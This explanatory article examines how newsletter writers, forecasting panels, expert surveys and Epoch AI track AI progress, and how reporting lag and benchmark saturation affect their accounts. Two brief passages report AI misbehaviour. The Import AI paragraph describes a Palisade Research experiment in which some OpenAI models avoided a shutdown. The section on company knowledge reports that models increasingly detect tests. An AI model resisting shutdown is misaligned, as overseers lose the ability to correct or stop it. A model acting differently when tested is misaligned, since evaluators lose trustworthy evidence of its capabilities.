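# Keeping a reliable, shared and current account of AI progress: who tries, how, and how well it works

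## What tracking AI involves and why accounts go out of date

Tracking progress in artificial intelligence (AI) means keeping a running public account of what AI systems can do, who builds and uses them, and what goes wrong with them. A tracker is any person, group or system that keeps such an account. Some trackers write newsletters, some maintain databases or run their own tests, and some work on government-commissioned reports. Most concentrate on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date.

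AI progress has been hard to track for years. The AI Index, a yearly statistical survey from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), observed in 2017 that even experts had a hard time following progress across the field, and the remark is still on the web page of Stanford HAI's *2025 AI Index Report* (2025). AI Digest, a website of interactive explainers run by the charity Sage, now calls it near impossible to keep up. AI Digest has an interest in saying so because it offers itself as a remedy, but the volume of research alone supports the claim.

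### What an account contains

A full account covers model releases, measured capabilities, the computing power behind the models, how many people and firms use them, incidents, company safety policies, and laws. The list of recent developments near the front of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of evidence that began with a government mandate, touches on nearly all of these. It records gains in mathematics and coding, more computing power used after a model's initial training, at least 700 million weekly users of the leading systems, growing evidence of AI use in real cyberattacks, new or revised safety frameworks at twelve companies in 2025, and a few jurisdictions that have begun to make such practices legal requirements.

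Some of this is easy to establish, such as a law's text and date, which anyone can look up. Capabilities are harder because somebody has to test for them, usually with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks used to score and compare AI models. The score depends on both the model and the harness, the software that supplies the model with tools, memory and retries during a test. The same model may do better in a different harness, so a score reported without its harness is hard to compare with others. The first score for a new model often comes from the company that built it. Such a score is a self-report, a figure that a company has published about itself and no outsider has checked, so readers have no way to know whether it is accurate.

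Benchmarks also become saturated, meaning that the best models score so high that the benchmark no longer separates them. The Decoder's *AI Index 2025 documents continued growth in AI capabilities and adoption* (2025) describes how researchers respond by building harder tests. Saturation can happen quickly. Performance on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark, rose from 60% to near 100% in a single year, according to Stanford HAI's *2026 AI Index Report* (2026). Anyone tracking progress with that benchmark would soon have needed a new one, and scores on a new benchmark are not a continuation of the old scores. In its summary of the year, Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) reports that AI capabilities are advancing faster than the ability to measure them.

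### Four standards that conflict

A good account of AI progress would be reliable, shared, current and usable. It is reliable if its statements are true and outsiders can check them, and shared if people with different interests accept it as common ground. It is current if the reporting lag, the time between an event and its appearance in the account, is short given how fast AI changes. It is usable if a policymaker without technical training can find the part that matters and act on it.

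Suppose that a company releases a model in early April 2026 and publishes its score on a coding benchmark. A newsletter writer can report the score within the hour, but this current account relies on the company's own claim. A university group that reruns the benchmark and wants its work peer reviewed might submit a paper to NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences. NeurIPS (2026) set a paper deadline of 6 May and a decision date of 24 September, so peer review there takes about twenty weeks.

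Agreement takes even longer. Planning for the report by Bengio and colleagues began in February 2025, and the report came out a year later. Before publication, drafts went to subject experts, senior advisers, companies, civil society groups and a panel with nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. On a similar schedule, a result that reviewers accepted in September 2026 would reach governments as an agreed finding in early 2027, about ten months after the model's release, and the company may well have replaced the model by then.

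Making an account easy to use also conflicts with keeping it precise. A minister's adviser wants one sentence, and the harness and the margin of error are the first details writers cut.

A tracker can reduce these conflicts by publishing a self-report immediately, labeling it unchecked, and correcting the entry once outsiders have tested the model. This works only if readers notice the label and come back for the correction.

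### How much there is to follow

Research papers are the largest stream. Many appear first on arXiv, an open repository where researchers post papers before peer review or without it. According to its *Article statistics for 2025*, arXiv took in 136,823 computer-science papers that year, an average of about 375 a day, and cross-listed another 15,395 from other subjects. The monthly total was 8,432 in January and peaked at 13,732 in October.

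Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counts about 258,000 English-language AI publications for 2024, of which about 62,500 were in repositories such as arXiv. Spending ten minutes on each of the repository papers would take one person more than 28 hours a day for a year.

The main conferences have grown at a similar or faster pace. Submissions to NeurIPS rose from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025, according to its *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025), and that year's programme lists 5,290 posters (NeurIPS, 2025). Submissions to the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) roughly doubled in one year. It received 12,107 for 2025, according to Paper Copilot's conference statistics page, *ICML 2025 Venue Overview*, and 24,661 for July 2026, of which it accepted 6,552 (ICML, 2026).

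Much of this volume contains little that is new. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026), in *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*, report that researchers are increasingly concerned about masses of submissions that do not necessarily advance the field, and that generative AI tools make the problem larger. They single out authors who submit many papers with small variations on one theme. Su and Su (2026), in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for self-ranking in reviews*, report that the number of good reviewers has grown much more slowly than the number of papers. Acceptance by a large conference is therefore probably a weaker filter for trackers than it used to be. Open-source AI projects are also numerous, but few attract much interest. Stanford HAI counted about 5.6 million AI-related projects on the code-sharing site GitHub in 2025, but only 206,880 had at least ten stars, a rough sign of interest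 from other users.

The list of important models is short by comparison. The AI Index takes its model counts from a database by the research group Epoch AI, whose staff select models as notable for state-of-the-art results, historical significance or high citation rates. The Index's 2026 edition reports 95 notable models for 2025, fewer than two a week. One person could read every announcement, but the main work is picking those 95 out of everything else and finding out what each can do.

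### The stages of the reporting lag

An event becomes known to a reader in five stages: the event itself, disclosure, checking, publication and reading. A delay at one stage can hold up the next, and different trackers lose time at different stages.

A company discloses a product launch on the day it happens, but it may disclose a model it uses only internally months later or never. Checking requires money, suitable tasks and access to the model, and peer review adds twenty weeks. By the dates in NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* (2026), the conference opens in Sydney on 6 December, ten weeks after decisions and seven months after the submission deadline, not counting the time spent on research and writing. On the blog Shape of Code (2026), the author puts the usual delay between doing the work and seeing the peer-reviewed paper at a year or two, while a preprint, a paper posted without waiting for review,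 appears the next day. Preprints shorten the lag by skipping review, so somebody else then has to do the checking.

Trackers tend to forget that an account keeps ageing between publication and reading. A yearly report may have a cut-off date, the last date from which it takes evidence, two months before publication. Its newest evidence is then two months old when the report comes out and fourteen months old just before the next edition, when the report is still the latest available.

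Publishing sooner can also mean publishing incomplete counts. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025), which uses a copy of the Epoch AI database from 17 March 2025, lists 61 notable models for 2024, down from 105 for 2023. The 2026 edition, which uses a copy from 12 February 2026, lists 98 for 2024 and 119 for 2023. Epoch AI had added older models in the meantime, and the fall between the two years shrank from 42% to 18%.

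Both editions warn in a footnote that the totals change. Even so, the 2026 edition opens by stating that companies and universities released fewer notable models in 2025 than in 2024 (95 against 98). Epoch AI had a year longer to add models to the 2024 count, and a few late entries for 2025 would erase the decline. Revisions can also lower a count. The total for 2018 fell from 51 in the 2025 edition to 37 in the 2026 edition. A recent figure may therefore be incomplete, and a reader who never sees the later edition may be left with the wrong trend.

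### What a delay costs

For a quantity that grows exponentially, simple arithmetic gives the cost of a delay. Let Q be the quantity and D its doubling time, the number of months in which it doubles. After t months its value is

Q(t) = Q(0) × 2^(t/D).

An account that is L months old gives the value at t − L. Divide the true value by the value in the account, and the starting value and the date both cancel:

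Q(t) / Q(t − L) = 2^(L/D).

If a quantity doubles every D months and an account of it is L months out of date, the account understates the quantity by a factor of 2^(L/D). With a lag of 12 months, the factor is 8 if the quantity doubles every 4 months and about 3.3 if it doubles every 7 months.

| Age of the account | Factor if the quantity doubles every 4 months | Factor if it doubles every 7 months |
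|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 1.04 | 1.02 |
| 1 month | 1.19 | 1.10 |
| 3 months | 1.68 | 1.35 |
| 6 months | 2.83 | 1.81 |
| 12 months | 8.00 | 3.28 |

Both doubling times are realistic, as they are close to published estimates for the time horizon that the research organisation METR measures. A time horizon is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The slower doubling time also matches the growth of the world's AI computing capacity, which Stanford HAI put at 3.3 times a year since 2022, or a doubling about every seven months. At that rate, a year-old capacity figure is too low by a factor of 3.3.

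The formula also implies that a tracker stays within 10% of the true value only if its lag L is below about 0.14 × D. That limit is about 17 days when the doubling time D is 4 months, and about four weeks when it is 7 months. An annual report can't stay that current, however carefully it is written, though a weekly newsletter can.

The calculation holds only while a quantity grows exponentially with a constant doubling time. It does not apply to benchmark scores, which cannot pass 100%, or to laws and incidents, which are single events. An account that stops in June lacks a law passed in July, and for a lawyer that gap may matter more than any factor in the table. But much of an older account stays true, including definitions, the history of earlier models and the explanation of how a test works.

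### The evidence dilemma, and what companies know first

Late accounts of AI progress matter most to people who have to make decisions. Bengio and colleagues say governments face an "evidence dilemma" because AI systems gain abilities quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. A government that acts on thin evidence may entrench measures that do not work, but one that waits for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm.

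In *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, Xavier (2026) recommends that public bodies monitor AI capabilities permanently, set rules in advance that tighten controls when defined warning signs appear, and review their arrangements on a fixed cycle, such as every three or six months. He presents this as a synthesis of existing work and has not tested it. A quantity that doubles every four months grows by a factor of 1.7 in three months and 2.8 in six, which is a reason to prefer the shorter cycle.

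Faster tracking would ease only part of the dilemma. People could learn sooner what a model can do, but evidence on how often people misuse that ability, and with what result, is available only after incidents happen and someone counts them.

AI companies have some of the evidence early. A developer tests a model, and may use it for its own work, before anyone outside sees it, and it holds the records of what the model did. Outsiders therefore depend on the companies for this evidence, and Bengio and colleagues give two examples. Several companies released new models in 2025 with extra safeguards because pre-release tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues also cite security analyses by AI companies on how criminals and state-associated groups use AI in cyber operations.

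Outsiders know less about AI models than they used to. Developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without the training code, according to Stanford HAI, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size or training duration of several of their largest systems. Analysts can still estimate computing power from hardware and usage. They have no similar way to estimate what they can't see about unreleased models, internal use and many incidents, so trackers rely on voluntary disclosure, legal reporting duties, leaks, or pre-deployment access, which allows an outside body to test a model before its release.

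Companies also have incomplete knowledge of their own models. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so developers could miss a dangerous capability. Even if a company shared everything it knew, outsiders would not learn from it about a capability it had missed.

### Six questions for any tracker

Trackers as different as a lone newsletter writer and a United Nations panel face the same pressures, and the same six questions apply to each. Who does the work? What sources does the tracker use, and how much does it rely on self-reports? How often does it update the account? The account can be no more current than its last update. How do people find errors, and do corrections reach those who read the first version? Who pays? A funder may have an interest in the findings and may also stop paying. Who uses the account? Even an accurate and recent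 account cannot inform a decision if no official reads it.

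## What one person can follow: newsletters, solo trackers and the record of experts

The smallest trackers are individuals with a blog or newsletter, who can publish without anyone's approval and report an event within hours. Four English-language examples show much of the variety: Zvi Mowshowitz's weekly round-ups of AI news, Simon Willison's blog for programmers, Jack Clark's research newsletter *Import AI*, and Zach Stein-Perlman's *AI Lab Watch*, a scorecard of company safety practices that he stopped maintaining in 2025.

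### How three of the writers work

Mowshowitz writes the blog *Don't Worry About the Vase*. He described his methods in August 2026 on *Pick Your Poison*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. According to the episode notes, he writes more than five long posts a week. One of these is a numbered round-up of the week's news, together with his opinion of it. The round-up is weekly, so *AI #134* came more than two and a half years after the first. In that issue he argues that one beneficial use doesn't show AI to be good in general, then introduces a new paper on the value of longer tasks.

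He finds most of his material on the social network X, where he reads posts and shares from about 500 chosen accounts. He follows their leads and only occasionally searches for something else. If none of those accounts notices an event, he will probably learn of it late.

For most of the blog's history, nobody checked a post before it went out. By August 2026, Mowshowitz was running finished posts through one of Anthropic's models, Fable or Opus, and asking for typos, conceptual errors, facts to check and points of disagreement. He said this improves the posts but slows them down. It takes about half an hour, and he had recently skipped it for one post because speed mattered more. He also tried Sol, an OpenAI model, but dropped it because it would report an error with 99% confidence and be wrong at least half the time. The check catches slips, but Mowshowitz alone decides which objections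 to accept, and he writes about Anthropic, the company that makes the model he uses.

Willison is a programmer, and much of his account comes from using the tools himself. In March 2025 he wrote that he posted almost every day, had posted every day in 2024, and aimed to publish a longer piece at least every two weeks (Willison, 2025). By mid-December 2025 he had tagged 2,345 posts "ai". When another developer described using AI to port an HTML parser to a new programming language, he could compare it with a port he had made with a coding agent. Such first-hand use partly makes up for the weaknesses of self-reports. It works best for programming, his own field, and less well for subjects such as biological risk.

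Readers pay for some of Willison's work. He sends a monthly summary to sponsors, who pay $10 a month, and everyone else gets it free a month later. This arrangement was still running in May 2026. The delay is a small drawback, and his daily posts are free immediately.

Clark builds each item in *Import AI* around a piece of research, with a headline, a one-line explanation and a section on what the researchers did and found. He also writes about policy, and in one issue he sets out what governments would need if they wanted to slow AI development, including ways to monitor computers and stop the production of advanced chips.

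Clark co-founded Anthropic, so he has a conflict of interest. One item in *Import AI* reports an experiment in which Palisade Research, a group that studies AI risks, told models from Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic that a computer was about to shut down. Some OpenAI models avoided the shutdown, and Clark's headline named OpenAI, which fits the finding. But a reader who relies on *Import AI* alone is letting a founder of one company choose which comparisons with its rivals deserve attention. His position presumably also gives him early knowledge of what frontier models can do, though he may not be free to publish it.

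### AI Lab Watch and what happens when the author stops

Stein-Perlman launched AI Lab Watch on 30 April 2024. He listed actions that AI companies could take to reduce risk and scored the companies on them. In *Introducing AI Lab Watch* (Stein-Perlman, 2024), he described the project as unincorporated, unfunded, unaffiliated and "just me", and asked readers for feedback. Because the project was unfunded, nobody with a stake in the scores was paying for them, but any upkeep was also unpaid.

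Stein-Perlman worked in bursts. He published two posts in the accompanying newsletter, *AI Lab Watch*, within three days in May 2024 and none between 4 November 2024 and 18 April 2025. In May 2025 he replaced the scorecard with one made from scratch. In *I made a new safety scorecard*, he also announced a second website, on the tests that companies run for dangerous capabilities. He believed it was approximately the only analysis of its kind and expected to add much more in June.

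About four months later, Stein-Perlman stopped, writing on the site that "as of September 2025, I'm no longer maintaining this website." He added that he might return or hand it to someone else, and gave no reason. The last newsletter, on the companies' policy advocacy, dates from the same month. Nine months later, the newsletter directory Reletter still listed *AI Lab Watch* as "Active" and "Weekly".

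AI Lab Watch was more vulnerable to losing its author than a newsletter would be. A daily blog is visibly out of date within a week of stopping, but a scorecard looks the same a year after its author leaves, and a reader who misses the notice may take old scores for current ones. AI Lab Watch's author also knew of few substitutes for it on the subject it covered.

The scores also depend heavily on one person's judgement. In the discussion of *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, Stein-Perlman wrote that he did not "feel great about the numbers" and saw the site mostly as a collection of information. When a reader asked why it then displayed so many numbers, he replied that they were much better than nothing and than any existing substitute. He may well be right. One author applies the same standard to every company, which makes the scores comparable, and readers know whom to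 challenge. But if he weighs a criterion badly, the error affects every company's score, and without a second assessor readers cannot tell how far another careful person would disagree.

### What the writers say about keeping up

Some solo trackers explain why they stop. In *Goodbye old format, Hello new site!*, jhave (2025) writes that he gave up another newsletter on AI research, after posting every week for two years, because he "was exhausted, and the amount of work was increasing." He replaced it with a web page of links that software generates almost automatically, which keeps readers up to date but omits most of the commentary.

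Mowshowitz still keeps pace, but it is demanding. He told The Cognitive Revolution that he now has far more events to follow, that people treat everything as too urgent for them to relax, and that he has largely lost the pauses in which he used to think. AI tools help him digest papers and policy documents, but they have raised the amount he expects to do in a day instead of freeing time. He still writes every word himself because writing is how he thinks. He says that sprinting can work for a month but not for a year, and he protects a day of rest from Friday evening.

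His account suggests that a diligent individual struggles more to judge developments than to notice them. A full-time reader can still notice nearly every major release, but runs short of time to test a claim, read the underlying paper, or think about whether last month's view still holds.

### A panel of experts and its forecasts

If full-time writers struggle to keep up, researchers with other jobs might be further behind. The best recent evidence comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), a non-profit research group, set up in 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) states that the panel aims to map what experts and the public believe about AI's capabilities, adoption and effects, and why. FRI plans to run monthly surveys for three years. Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute AI Progress Forecasting Panel* records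 a recommended grant of $1,071,000 over two years to support the work, under its programme on potential risks from advanced AI.

In each monthly survey, or wave, FRI asks three groups numerical questions: experts, superforecasters (people with a strong record in past forecasting tournaments) and members of the public. For LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), on AI in science, FRI collected answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. The experts were 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 think-tank researchers, so most do not build AI systems. FRI closed the wave on 15 September 2025 and released the results eight weeks later, on 10 November.

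Outside readers soon found a mistake in the launch report. FRI had asked panelists what share of the panel would, at the end of 2030, pick "rapid progress" as the best description of events. It then presented the experts' average answer, 23%, as the probability of rapid progress. These differ because a panelist who is sure that progress will be slow may still expect a quarter of the panel to judge otherwise. FRI changed the wording in both the report and the post after the criticism, according to the discussion under FRI's *Introducing LEAP*. A solo writer can correct an error just as fast, but outsiders could spot this one because FRI had published its full questions.

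Two of LEAP's forecasts help show whether experts are up to date. In the fourth wave, which ran from 20 November to 20 December 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked for forecasts of the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a benchmark of very difficult programming problems. The median expert forecast 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. FRI's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then scored 33%, matching the median forecast for the end of 2030. FRI concludes that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress, and notes that experts' forecasts were also too low on three older benchmarks.

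The experts' forecast was probably too low, but this result is too weak to show by how much. GPT-5.2's score is for problems from the third quarter of 2025, and FRI warns that scores on later sets may be lower. According to a comment below the article, the set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five of them, while earlier models had solved one each and three between them. A forecast of 14% corresponds to about two problems, so the experts were off by about three. A standard 95% confidence interval for five successes in 15 runs from about 15% to 58%.

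The other forecast concerned METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate. In the eighth wave, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute gave a baseline of 1.5 hours and asked for the longest horizon any model would reach by the end of the year. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

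Growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months implies a doubling time of about seven months. With a doubling time of four months, the horizon would reach about 6.4 hours by the end of the year. The median expert had in effect assumed the slower trend, but METR's figure then rose by most of the expected amount in under three weeks.

### Foresight and knowledge of the present

These may be failures of foresight, since someone can know exactly what today's models can do and still misjudge next year's. An informal poll of METR's own staff, quoted in a comment on the forecasting page *Best AI time horizon by August 2026*, supports this explanation. The staff gave an average probability of 68% that the 50% time horizon would pass 16 hours by the end of 2026, and 29% that it would pass 32 hours. Hardly anyone knows the current value better than they do, but they were still unsure about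 its next doubling.

People who follow AI closely also change their expectations. In the blog post *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), an author at the AI safety group Redwood Research judged after GPT-5 that full automation of AI research before 2028 had become less likely. Within about a year, the same blog published a revision in the other direction. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE means software engineering) attributes the change to two successive rounds of models that beat the author's expectations.

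One group of forecasters did rather well. In a survey by AI Digest, 421 people, most with some professional or academic experience in AI, predicted where several measures would stand at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the outcomes.

| Measure | Value when the survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
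| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (coding) | 55.0% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 2.0% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

AI Digest recruited mainly through its own newsletter and posts on X, so the respondents already followed AI closely. Half of them expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030. Their forecasts were close on three or four of the five benchmarks and too low by almost half on revenue. Experts who follow AI less closely may well have done worse, although nobody put the same questions to both groups. The outcome for SWE-bench Verified is well below the near 100% that Stanford HAI reports for it, and different harnesses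 or dates may explain the gap.

The revenue question allows a rough separation of the two kinds of error. A forecast of this type is a starting value multiplied by expected growth. The starting value of $4.7 billion rested on an OpenAI figure from August 2024, and Epoch AI puts the true value at the end of that year at about $6.4 billion. The median forecast of $16 billion is 3.4 times the stale figure. Apply the same growth to the correct one and the forecast becomes $21.8 billion:

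30.4 / 16 = (6.4 / 4.7) × (30.4 / 21.8), or about 1.9 = 1.36 × 1.39.

By this calculation, the old baseline accounts for roughly half of the miss and underestimated growth for the other half. Epoch AI attributes more of the miss to underestimated growth, because many respondents wrote that they expected revenue to double or triple and it rose almost fivefold. Either way, part of the error came from an outdated baseline that the survey itself had supplied. The same thing happened with SWE-bench Verified. Some respondents reasoned from 55% because the organisers updated the reference values several weeks after opening the survey, although OpenAI's o3 model had already reached 71.7%.

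The LEAP forecast of the time horizon may have a similar flaw. The April summary of a programmer's newsletter, announced on 4 May, included a section on Claude Mythos (Willison, 2026). METR added the model to its chart, the baseline for the forecast, four days later. Part of the jump from 1.5 to 3.1 hours was therefore reporting lag in the measure. The newsletter did not give a comparable number for the model.

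None of these surveys directly tests whether experts are up to date, which would require asking them for the current best score without supplying it. The evidence does show that even attentive people reason from whatever figure they are given, so when a tracker publishes an old baseline, everyone who forecasts from it starts from an outdated figure.

LEAP has gained an audience. A September 2026 Bloomberg article, published in Greek as insider.gr's *Θα πεθάνουμε όλοι από την τεχνητή νοημοσύνη;*, called the Forecasting Research Institute's surveys the best attempt the writer knew of to put numbers on AI's future. The panel was still running that summer, and the institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* covers its tenth wave.

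### A survey that took 21 months

Eight weeks is a quick turnaround between the last answer and publication for a survey of experts. AI Impacts, a research project that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, collected the answers for its fourth round in December 2024 and published them in September 2026, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business news site. In 21 months, a quantity that doubles every seven months grows eightfold, and one that doubles every four months grows about 38-fold.

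The sample was older still, since AI Impacts drew it from researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023. It wrote to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. Staff at the frontier companies, who see new models first, are probably underrepresented because those companies publish less and less at such venues.

Surveys of this size can be published faster. For the previous round, *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), AI Impacts questioned 2,778 researchers in October 2023 and had a preprint available by the end of January 2024. The peer-reviewed version appeared in October 2025, two years after the fieldwork. In an online forum post from July 2025, *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, AlexChalk (2025) asked for something newer. Katja Grace, the lead author of the surveys,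 replied within two days that the 2024 results should be out soon, but they were not published for another 14 months.

During that wait, policy analysts used the older round. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), from the research organisation RAND, makes several recommendations to the US government. Written in early 2026, it cites 2047 as the median date for high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that outperform humans at every task. That date comes from what it describes as the most recent large survey, which researchers had answered in October 2023. In the unpublished answers from December 2024, the median had already moved to 2042.

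The delay probably did little harm for that question, because five years is a small shift compared with the effect of wording. When AI Impacts asked the same researchers when machines could automate every occupation, the median answer was 2098, 56 years later than for high-level machine intelligence. The answers on risk changed more. The median estimate of the chance that AI leads to human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power rose from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024. A government weighing safety rules in 2025 would have had reason to want the 2024 figure. Sarma and colleagues warn that annual assessments will be too slow if transformative capabilities emerge in the late 2020s, and the answers behind their own survey figure were by then more than two years old.

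## A research group that keeps databases: Epoch AI

Many of the figures that newsletter writers, forecasters and yearly reports use come from Epoch AI, the research group behind the AI Index's model counts. It began in 2021 as a group of volunteers who collected data on hundreds of machine learning models, according to Epoch AI's *Making sense of AI*. The success of their 2022 paper on training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, led them to found an organisation. *Announcing Epoch* describes a founding team of seven, and Epoch's impact report for 2022 counts 13 staff, equal to nine full-time posts.

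Epoch AI's *Our funding* lists nine grants from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, worth $47.8 million in total, or about 96% of the listed donations with a stated amount. The largest grant, $22.7 million, dates from October 2026. Epoch AI would struggle to continue at its present size if this funder stopped giving.

Epoch AI also works for the companies whose models it scores. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic have all hired it for tests or benchmarks, and it has advised the UK's technology department and the EU AI Office. It names these clients but does not publish what they pay. It also invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor shares, so it gains when the industry it measures does well. However, Epoch AI makes no policy recommendations, does not lobby, and says it looks for full editorial independence when choosing partners.

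Epoch AI's main products are a database of AI models, records of chips and data centres, a hub of benchmark results, and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Coefficient Giving gave $2.74 million for the data-centre tracker in March 2026. Epoch also summarises new findings in a newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*. In the 11 November issue, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. They also report that quarterly additions of computing capacity have grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, down from about 6 in 2023. Stanford HAI's growth rate of 3.3 times a year since 2022 includes that faster period, so it probably overstates current growth.

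### One entry in the model database

According to Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, a model can enter the database if it has reliable documentation, learns from data and has been trained. Staff then decide whether it is notable. It qualifies if it advances the state of the art, is historically significant, has many users, has more than 5,000 citations or was expensive to train. The cost thresholds are $1 million in 2023 dollars and 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far. In its guide to the data fields, Epoch AI counts 3,731 models, 1,128 of them notable.

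These rules change over time. The older *Epoch Database Guide* set the citation threshold at 1,000. A model with 3,000 citations and no other claim to notability would have qualified under that guide but would not qualify now. This may partly explain why the AI Index's count for 2018 fell from 51 to 37 between two editions.

The most important number in an entry is often training compute. Staff take it from the developer's publication if they can, and otherwise estimate it in one of two ways, as Epoch AI's *AI Models* explains. The first uses the model's design and training data. For most language models, a standard approximation is

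compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the pieces of text it trains on. The factor is six because, for each token, each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model processes the token and about four when the training program works out how to adjust the parameter. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens would take about 6 × 10²⁴ operations.

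The second way uses the hardware:

compute = chips × peak speed per chip × share of peak speed achieved × training time.

Suppose the developer of the same model ran 2,000 chips, each with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations a second, at 40% of that peak for 87 days. Multiplying these figures also gives about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. When a developer discloses enough for both calculations, researchers can check one against the other.

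Epoch AI attaches one of three labels to the number to show how far off it may be. "Confident" means within a factor of 3 in either direction, "Likely" within a factor of 10 and "Speculative" within a factor of 30. According to its *Changelog*, Epoch AI has defined these ranges as 90% confidence intervals since June 2024, so the true value should fall outside the range for about one estimate in ten. For the model above, a Confident estimate would run from 2 × 10²⁴ to 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations, and a Speculative one from 2 × 10²³ to 1.8 × 10²⁶, a 900-fold range. Each entry has notes on how staff made the estimate, and readers can report mistakes by email.

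### Closed models

Both methods need facts that the leading companies now often withhold, such as a model's size or how long it was trained, so an analyst must guess at least one input.

Epoch AI can measure a model's capability from outside, but not its training compute. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, and Bogaart and colleagues published a capability score for it two days later, but their item on the release contains no estimate of its training compute. The table behind Epoch AI's analysis of the ECI trend also has scores for dozens of models from 2026 and no compute figures. An estimate for one of the closed models may still exist elsewhere in the database, but it would have to rest on guesses about chips, time or size, and would probably deserve the Speculative label.

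The gap also affects which models count as frontier models. Epoch AI's *Overview* of the database defines a frontier model as one that was among the top ten in training compute when it came out. Nobody can apply that rule with confidence to a model whose compute is uncertain by a factor of 30.

Researchers can get around some secrecy with indirect evidence. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describes how Epoch AI's economists compared two countries' trade records. From April 2024 to June 2025, Chinese records show servers worth $3.8 billion arriving from Malaysia, but Malaysian records show only $0.6 billion in exports to China. The difference is consistent with chip smuggling but does not prove it. The same issue gives an estimate of how many AI agents the chips shipped through 2027 could run. The estimate is a range of 30 to 60 million for Claude Fable 5, a closed model, and a single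 figure of 1.9 billion for DeepSeek V4 Pro, whose weights are public.

### How the ECI turns many benchmarks into one score

Ho, Denain and colleagues point out that a bad model and an extremely bad one both score 0% on a benchmark. Together with saturation at the top of the scale, this means that any single benchmark covers only a short stretch of AI history. The ECI links benchmarks through models that have been tested on several of them.

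If model A scores 90% on an old benchmark and 20% on a new one, the new benchmark is evidently harder. If model B scores 60% on the new benchmark, it is probably more capable than A, even if nobody ran it on the old one. The ECI applies this reasoning to all the available scores at once, with a method that educational testers use to compare students who sat different exams.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula. Let C be a model's capability, which is its ECI score, D a benchmark's difficulty on the same scale, and α the benchmark's slope. The expected score is

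score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty has an expected score of 50%. The slope, α, sets how quickly the expected score rises with capability. To get from 20% to 80%, a model must gain 2 × ln 4 / α points of capability, or about 2.8 / α. Two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, show the effect of the slope.

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
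|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

ARC-AGI separates models near its own difficulty well but saturates soon. WeirdML is useful for longer and separates models less sharply.

A program searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best fit the scores. The scale is arbitrary, so Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and places all other models relative to these two. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks and counts 264 models with a score. Epoch AI runs 13 of the benchmarks itself, takes results for 32 from outside leaderboards and relies on developers' own reports for 14. Developers may choose which results to publish, but these 14 are mostly older tests, such as GSM8K and HellaSwag, that have little influence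 on the ranking of current models.

Epoch AI's own tests matter because the set-up alone can change a result. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports that one model scored between 74% and 80% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions, depending on the set-up. For its hub, Epoch AI runs most models 16 times on that benchmark and publishes the average with a margin of error.

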